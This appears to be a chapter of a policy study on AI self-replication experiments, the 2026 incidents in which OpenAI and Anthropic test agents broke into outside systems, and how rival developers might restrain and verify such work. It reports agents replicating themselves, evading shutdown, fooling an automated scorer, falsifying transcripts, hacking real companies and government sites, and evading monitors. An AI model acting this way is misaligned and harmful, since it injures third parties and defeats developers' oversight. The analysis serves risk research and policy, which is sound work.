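In the first widely discussed test, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models control of a computer and told them to replicate themselves on it (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in nine. Neither model refused. In one failed trial, the system identified a possible technical conflict and shut down its own model.

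The paper's title overstates what this set-up can show. The copy ran on the same machine as the original, so the model did not have to find, gain access to or pay for another one. The researchers had earlier seen a system copy itself between two machines on their local network. In a further trial, a system escaped shutdown by copying itself, but only because somebody had added code instructing it to do so.

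*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the next experiment, a harder one that tested 32 systems ten times each. Each system had to log in to a service to get a second virtual machine, move its files there, install missing software and start a copy that could answer a greeting. The larger models had two hours and the smaller ones 40 minutes. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in 70 per cent of trials. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a home computer, succeeded in 30 per cent.

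The researchers supplied the login details, and both virtual machines were on one physical server. Nobody was trying to find the copy, and it did not have to pay for the server.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own models could complete only a few of the steps. Pan and colleagues think those companies failed to draw out everything their models could do, but the tests also differed. The companies asked their models to install a small open-weight model, whereas the Fudan systems copied themselves, so each copy could in principle make another. However, DeepMind's test used a commercial cloud service, while Fudan's used a simplified imitation of one.

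### RepliBench and the missing steps

In November 2024, METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat. It suggested that such agents could support themselves through email fraud, and found no decisive barrier to their spreading widely. METR was analysing what capable agents might do, and did not show that any existing model could do it.

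RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests the steps of replication separately. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best on simplified tests of obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto a machine and keep their access to it.

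A system can score well on each step and still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence. If it has an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four steps and cannot retry, it will complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. The institute thought the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in the real world. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* made a similar judgement, because models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require.

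*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the 2025 Fudan experiment as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot, and therefore called the overall evidence "speculative". The results probably conflict partly because Fudan's systems replicated in an environment that made copying easy. The rating covers only models available by mid-2025, and results have changed a great deal since then.

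### Tests in 2026

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American group, had models break into a server and then install a working copy of a model on it. The commercial models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

| Model | Weights it copied | Successes in all runs | Success rate when it did not refuse |
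|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5's | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5's | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5's | 29 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5's | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5's | 12 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 59 | 33% |

In a separate trial, after a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it. The model needs only one data-centre chip, which rents for a dollar or two an hour.

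The servers were easy targets. The researchers had built each one with a single simple weakness and no defences, and they told the models where to find it. Few computers on the internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, described the result as "more a worm with a planner attached". (A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself.)

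In October Anthropic described its own tests, which were also simplified, with some security steps removed. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. These tests suggest that the remaining steps are no longer difficult for the best models, but they give no evidence about the steps Anthropic removed. Anthropic also warned that small models might be only months away from replicating on small devices, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). That would greatly increase the number of machines a copy could use.

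The three tests with the most detailed results cover different steps:

| Step | Fudan, 2025 | RepliBench | Palisade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining computing power | Researchers supplied the login | Simplified | Models broke into a prepared server |
| Copying the weights | Yes | Tested separately | Yes, but commercial models copied another model's |
| Starting the copy | Yes | Tested separately | Yes |
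| Paying for it | No | Raising money, simplified | No |
| Surviving shutdown | Only in a side experiment | Keeping access, simplified | No |

Payment may not remain an obstacle for long. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls financially self-supporting agents a "near-term possibility" and notes that people already use agents for trading and freelance work. But earning money is easier for an agent that can use its user's bank account and identity than for one that has to hide.

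### Whether models copy themselves unprompted

The Fudan and Palisade success rates measure ability, because the researchers told the models to replicate. A developer's risk from its own system also depends on how often the model would try to replicate without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by late 2025.

Other researchers have prompted models to attempt replication by putting them under pressure. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tried to replicate while managing a group of computers under strain. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control.

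Some of these replication attempts may just be competent work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one test in which an agent has to keep an AI service running as demand changes, and another in which an automated process keeps shutting parts of the service down. Human engineers routinely add copies of a program in both situations, so an agent that does the same may be following its instructions sensibly, unless it ignores a limit somebody has set.

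### Why a runaway copy has little military value

A state benefits from a weapon if it can aim and stop it. It could do neither with a self-sustaining copy of an AI model that takes no orders, and the copy would have no more reason to attack the state's rival than to attack the state itself.

The developer of an escaped model would also be among the first harmed. The escaping copy would start on the developer's own machines or its customers', and it would need advanced chips, of which the United States has more than any other country. The escape would also put the model's weights on outside computers, where a rival could seize them. A company that keeps its models secret could lose its most valuable asset to a competitor that had done nothing to cause the escape.

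In the payoff model, the gain from being the only developer with a runaway copy (*b*) and the loss from lacking one (*l*) are therefore both close to zero. Any noticeable harm from a developer's own system (*s*) is then enough to produce parallel restraint, even between unequally exposed rivals.

But few developers would want to release a runaway copy anyway. One is much more likely to result from an accident with a capable agent than from a deliberate release. The decision that matters is whether to build such agents, and *b* is large for that decision because customers will pay for an agent that can manage computers by itself. For a firm to hold back, its fear of a runaway copy would have to outweigh that commercial gain, even though the firm would bear only part of the damage.

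The developers' safety policies suggest that the danger of autonomous replication does not motivate them to show restraint. Both OpenAI and Anthropic once treated it as a capability that would require stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. The companies loosened these commitments while test scores were rising, though they may think that their rules on hacking and misalignment cover the same danger.

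### Who might still accept the risk

A state might want an AI that replicates under its control. Governments have used self-spreading programs for years, which supports Bonifacic's view in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) that the threat is "less novel than it seems". Stuxnet, a worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached tens of thousands of computers but did its physical damage to Iranian centrifuges. An AI agent could adapt to an unfamiliar network and return after defenders had removed it. Air and colleagues list espionage, sanctions evasion and lasting access to hacked systems among the reasons state-aligned groups might use one.

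This is the most serious objection, because it makes *b* positive, but it applies less strongly to copying a whole model than to hacking in general. A state can usually keep the model at home and direct an attack from there, as the hackers who used Claude for espionage did, without leaving its weights in enemy hands. Replication helps mainly when the attacker expects to lose its connection to the target, as it might in a war, which is also when it would find the agent hardest to call back. As NotPetya showed, a government may take this risk even with much simpler software.

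A firm may instead believe that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption of the model's saved weights, stricter isolation, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a job. Encryption and isolation make it harder for a model to obtain its own weights, the step that Palisade's tests of commercial models left out. The 81 per cent success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence of whether that model could escape from Anthropic, and better evidence of what an outsider could do with a commercial model and a set of open weights.

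Confidence in these safeguards is limited. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. Both companies released their models anyway. They tried to reduce the danger while keeping the capability, as governments did when they moved nuclear tests underground.

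Rivals may also differ in how easily a runaway copy could survive on their networks. A country with few advanced chips offers a copy fewer places to run, and a government with tight control over its data centres and internet connections might remove it sooner. China may have some advantage over the United States on both counts. However, having fewer suitable machines would not protect a country from copies running elsewhere, since a copy in Virginia could still attack a hospital in Shanghai. Unequal exposure would matter most to a state that wanted a replicating weapon, because the less vulnerable side would have less reason to give up such a weapon.

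The mutual vulnerability argument is weakest for open-weight models. Anyone can already copy Qwen or GLM, and in some of Palisade's runs the agent downloaded the public weights instead of transferring them. The developer has no secret to lose, and a replicating version could start anywhere, so Alibaba would be no more exposed than many other companies. Self-copying still lets a model spread quickly to other people's machines without human help. Nobody can recall a released model, so its developer has to show restraint before release.

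### What a limit could cover

Replication requires little beyond ordinary system administration. Anyone setting up an AI service also has to get access to a machine, transfer large files, install software and fix problems. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Much of the later improvement was in transferring and installing the model, which any company with its own servers would want an agent to do well.

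In the Fudan results, success also rose with general ability, with a correlation of 0.69 between a model's score on a broad set of tests and its replication rate. A developer could train a model to refuse requests to replicate, but it could hardly remove the underlying skills without making the model much less useful. Refusals are also unreliable. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of Palisade's 82 runs and went ahead in the other 36.

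A limit would therefore have to cover what people do with these skills. Governments could prohibit anyone from training or instructing a system to spread to computers without the owners' permission. They could also forbid replication tests on open networks, require developers to prevent agents from accessing their own weights, and make cloud companies check who is renting their chips. A rule based on purpose, like the ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind, would allow legitimate uses, but a developer could claim that a replicating weapon was a maintenance tool.

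*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes requiring organisations to register each copy of an agent at the moment of replication. The rule would prohibit unregistered copying in advance, because agents act too fast for people to approve every copy. An organisation could be liable for whatever an unregistered copy did, and registered agents might also have to report any unregistered ones they encountered.

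Such a rule would add little work for honest companies, since they already need to know what is running on their machines. It would not constrain a runaway copy or a criminal using an open-weight model. But it could help a cloud company notice an unregistered copy early, while there were still few enough copies to shut down.

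## Incidents: AI agents that harmed their own developers, and how firms responded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took control of parts of its research network and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Until then, the harm a developer might suffer from its own system (*s* in the payoff model) had been largely hypothetical. The responses of OpenAI and its rivals are some of the best available evidence of whether such harm leads a firm to show restraint.

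### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It uses the results to help decide what safeguards a model needs before release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it ran the tests without some of its usual safeguards to see the most the models could do. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a more restricted form. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

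No model had solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have been impossible. Instead of giving up, the agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI says they attacked Hugging Face to find the solutions. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records, and in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) they say they think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, because many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible.

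An agent that copies an answer spoils one test result, but an agent that learns to fool the scorer could make the developer misjudge the model itself. Wijk and colleagues also found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the changes were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true only if the investigators and the monitors used different records.

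The agents harmed OpenAI before they harmed anyone else. In late June they took control of an internal service that supplied software to research machines, and on 4 July their heavy use made it unavailable. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. They may also have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says customer data and products were unaffected.

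At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described a less serious breach, mentioning only a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still investigating when it wrote the disclosure, and did not yet know whose agents were responsible. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

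Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. The Decoder reports that they carried out roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days and compromised credentials on four other platforms. The number of organisations known to be involved grew as OpenAI reviewed more of its models' past activity. *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. That figure covers more than the July attack and does not measure how many organisations suffered damage.

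Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Safeguards that reduce exposure to third parties had made it harder for a victim to respond, and a Chinese developer's decision to release its model had helped that victim deal with an attack that originated with an American developer.

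### Missed warnings and the cost of repair

The main dates show how long OpenAI took to understand what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to a cyber test but decided not to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff discovered that agents had taken over the internal software service |
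| 7 July | OpenAI resumed cyber tests after making some repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role |

The Decoder, writing before the technical report, said that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible. The gap was nearly eight weeks if counted from the May warning. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI found out.

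OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner, and says its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of those signals in early July. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report says little about its decisions or safety culture. This criticism is fair because the report explains the technical failures in great detail but not why the people who saw the May and June warnings thought the tests could continue.

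Neither company has published the cost of its repairs. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and rebuild a cluster of machines, a database and storage systems. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and hired outside investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it monitors, a continuing expense that may eventually exceed the cost of the repairs.

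### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Like OpenAI's tests, these were meant to measure hacking ability before release. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake by Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, gave them access.

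In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. It recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised the target was real.

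The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day it had identified all three. It began notifying the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic gave no figure for the cost.

These incidents harmed others, not Anthropic, which ran its tests on machines with no access to its sensitive systems. They added to its *s* only indirectly, perhaps through lawsuits or lost customers. This separation protected Anthropic from its agents and so gave it less reason to fear them. OpenAI's case shows more clearly how a developer can be exposed to its own system.

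Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a model acting against its developer's intentions). This is reasonable for the research model, which stopped on its own, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising a real company. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour.

### Other firms, and the lack of Chinese reports

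Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In September OpenAI disclosed more incidents from the summer, involving the American government. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents used developer keys to collect data from the Department of Education and posted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. All the information was already public. Transluce, a separate evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the education department's website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The harm was slight, but the agents acted without permission on the systems of their developer's own government.

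Coverage of these events includes no comparable public accounts from Chinese developers. A detailed article in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), describes the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic but mentions none in China.

This is poor evidence that Chinese developers have had no incidents. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for up to three months, and it found them only by searching its records after a rival's disclosure. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had published an account of it. A developer that kept fewer records, or did not search them, would have nothing to report. One that did find something might keep quiet to avoid embarrassing itself or its government. Developers of open-weight models might also never learn of incidents on customers' machines, since most of the people running these models do not work for the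 developer.

Chinese developers may also have actually had fewer incidents. The American models that caused the most harm were unusually capable, and the best Chinese models have trailed by several months. If that lag is the reason, the difference in incidents may not last.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI restricted its research in stages:

| Period in 2026 | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
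| From late July | The research model and its derivatives, and at first many research runs with code or internet tools | Products, and research that OpenAI cleared to resume |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Late September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers |

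In the August announcement, OpenAI also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, with no date for resuming it. It cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at that level can attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework.

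The September pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service, although OpenAI had meant it to work without internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused the rest of the work in the table. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would wait until it had confirmed the repair and tested its systems further. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that frontier training now takes place without internet access.

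OpenAI also held back a finished model, announcing on 28 September that it would delay GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is clearly dual-use, because customers want an agent that keeps trying, but the same quality had helped make the research model dangerous in July.

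The new rules deal mostly with how to stop a model and when to review it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the company said in November it could now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also said jobs would stop automatically if monitors detected a model reaching the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

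OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule could stop a project during development, when a firm can still avoid most of the danger to itself. But OpenAI was still working on the framework and describes a full safety case, like those required in aviation, as a goal.

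### What moved the firms

OpenAI's behaviour in early July is evidence that danger to itself was not always enough to restrain it. On 5 July it discovered that agents had taken over one of its own services, and two days later it resumed cyber tests. On 19 July, after a more serious intrusion, staff began stopping the tests before they knew of any connection with Hugging Face, so harm to OpenAI alone was enough to stop a test. The company stopped training models only after it knew it had harmed somebody else, and by then it had several reasons to act.

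The September pause is better evidence that OpenAI feared its own systems. The agent reached only a public chatbot and reportedly harmed no one, yet the company stopped a wider range of work than it had in August. It may also have been concerned about its reputation, since it announced the pause within hours of disclosing the incidents on government websites.

Liability probably mattered, but the timing is hard to interpret. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, after the company had announced the first long pause, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI could easily have foreseen such investigations, and it had brought in outside lawyers while responding to the incident.

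The federal government gave OpenAI little reason to slow down. In September President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but he also told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump. But Condon reports pressure from lawmakers and technology experts, so the company may have been trying to prevent stricter rules from Congress.

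Reputation explains Anthropic's disclosure better than it explains the company's decision to stop testing. The victims had not noticed the attacks, so Anthropic might have been able to keep them secret. By publishing them, it could show that it had looked for problems without waiting for a complaint, and it listed several ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) calls the two companies bitter rivals, and each has an interest in seeming more careful than the other. But Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, a week before the public knew, and the simplest explanation for stopping then is concern about further harm.

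One firm's accident can therefore change a rival's estimate of its own danger. Anthropic stopped testing because it had learned that its own tests might be doing the same thing, not in return for a concession from OpenAI.

### Pauses without conditions and offers with them

All of these pauses were parallel restraint, because neither company made them depend on what the other did. When OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But 北京商报 reports that after its own incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training. These measures were much closer to OpenAI's response than Anthropic's statement suggests, but nothing indicates that the two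 companies coordinated.

Parallel restraint was tolerable partly because it was brief. The best OpenAI and Anthropic models were so closely matched that a two-week delay could matter between them, but it mattered much less against China, whose best open models were months behind. The pauses show that OpenAI would accept a short delay without any promise from its rivals, but not that it would accept a long one.

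OpenAI has changed its policy on responding to rivals since 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the framework OpenAI adopted that year let it adjust its safety requirements, possibly by relaxing them, if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This was almost the opposite of an offer to slow down, since OpenAI did not promise to be more cautious if rivals were careful.

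By September 2026 the company's leaders sounded much more cautious. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay quoted by Willison (2026) that the need for defensive AI must not become "an excuse for recklessness". By the end of the month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. OpenAI also promised to work for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop, even if those standards held back its own models.

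OpenAI's most detailed offer came in late November. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI that calls for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind, and that under common rules, each developer would know what its rivals had to do.

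This is a proposal for reciprocal restraint, which OpenAI justifies by *l*, the loss from lacking what a rival has. But the proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI has not named a date or a project that it would stop if Anthropic, Google or a Chinese developer stopped too. Amodei's plan for coordination among firms and then governments has the same weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered to negotiate a slowdown, a much smaller commitment than offering to begin one.

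### Whether containment makes firms less afraid

Some of OpenAI's actions suggest that an incident could make a firm more willing to continue, because finding and fixing the fault makes it more confident that it can handle the next model. OpenAI took 12 days to realise that the agents that reached the internet on 8 July had attacked another company. In September, according to 北京商报, its monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and reviewers received it three minutes later. Being able to catch an escaping agent that quickly gives a firm less reason to fear building one.

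OpenAI also kept developing the capability that had caused the trouble. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking and described the stronger safeguards that would accompany its release. OpenAI's *Safety* section lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November and Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on 9 November. The commercial gain from AI development was growing too. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that while Pachocki was hoping for an industry-wide slowdown, the company described how much AI was speeding up its research.

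Good containment can also make an agreement harder to reach. In the earlier payoff table, safeguards that cut *s* from 4.5 to 1 would turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Each rival would have less to fear from its own systems but would still be exposed to the other's, and to any third party that obtained the capability without the safeguards.

The objection explains the events between July and September less well. If the first incident had made OpenAI complacent, it would probably have made a repair after the much milder September incident and kept working. Instead, it paused more work and delayed a model a few days later. It also said it expected to pause again as new problems appeared. OpenAI seems to have become more alarmed over those months, or at least quicker to stop work.

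OpenAI also had good reason not to trust its repairs too much. The September incident happened after the company had spent weeks strengthening its defences, in a training run that already penalised escape attempts. In October outside testers found several new weaknesses in its internal systems. Its monitors depend partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's real motives. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

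EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. The company then added monitoring and faster ways to stop a job. Whether this lowers *s* depends on how fast the models improve. If the safeguards halve the chance of an incident but a more capable model would do twice the damage, OpenAI's exposure stays the same. A long period without incidents could still easily persuade its staff that the exposure had fallen.

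## Technical studies: whether restraint could be verified

A shared danger can put two rivals in a trust dilemma, but it doesn't tell either of them whether the other is holding back.

In the payoff model with *s* = 4.5, a side should hold back if it is at least 50 per cent sure that its rival is doing the same. Suppose it is only 40 per cent sure, and inspectors who would catch 60 per cent of violations visit the rival and find none. Its confidence should then rise to about 63 per cent, which is enough. But if the loss from falling behind (*l*) is 20 instead of 5, a side has to be 97 per cent sure, and to get there from 40 per cent it would need inspectors who catch about 98 per cent of violations. A side can do without checks only if it fears its own system so much that it would hold back whatever its rival did.

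### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Forbidden work can look just like permitted work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. It assesses how easily an observer can distinguish each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and the economy use it. Wide use matters because an inspector checking one thing will see many others.

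| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects for a limit | Warships and aircraft: limits are possible if inspections are restricted or unnecessary |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: limits are possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: a "dead zone" for agreements |

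Limits on a technology can become easier to verify as the technology changes. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, partly because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

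Limits on anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, became harder to verify. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989, and by then a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They are extrapolating, because their data exclude technologies that only improve other weapons and include just five cases in the dead zone. The only arms treaty among those cases, the Biological Weapons Convention, had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union cheated. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities, but a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

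In their later chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts. This could work for a drone that a government openly owns, but a hacking agent is more useful to its owner if nobody can recognise it.

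### What else inspectors would learn

Inspection can also make the inspected state less safe. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit arms. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without them. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

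Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret project costs 1 to attempt, has a 10 per cent chance of success in a year and would gain the cheater 50 if it worked. Without discounting future gains, cheating is worth 4 on average. Suppose also that complying with the agreement is worth 10, which the cheater loses if the project succeeds or if the other side catches it first. If the chance of being caught is *t*, the expected loss is 1 + 9*t*. The agreement can hold if this loss is at least 4, which means the other side must detect at least a third of such projects in a year.

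If spies can detect cheating on that scale, inspectors are unnecessary. If they can't, the suspected state has to open its facilities, and the agreement has to survive what inspectors learn there. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is obeying the rules may also learn how to sabotage it. In some cases, any access that would expose cheating would also be unsafe to grant.

### What an inspector could see of each capability

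| Evidence | Cyber-offence | Persuasion | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Their size, but not whether coding skills are for attack or repair | Their size, which has little effect on persuasiveness | Their size, though small models have already replicated in tests |
| Evaluation results | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws | Effect on volunteers' opinions | Ability to copy a model to a prepared machine |
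| Deployments | Who has access to a model | Public chatbots, but not covert accounts | Registered copies, and weights leaving a data centre |
| Actual use | Attacks that victims notice | Some campaigns, but rarely their effects | Unexplained copies on other people's machines |

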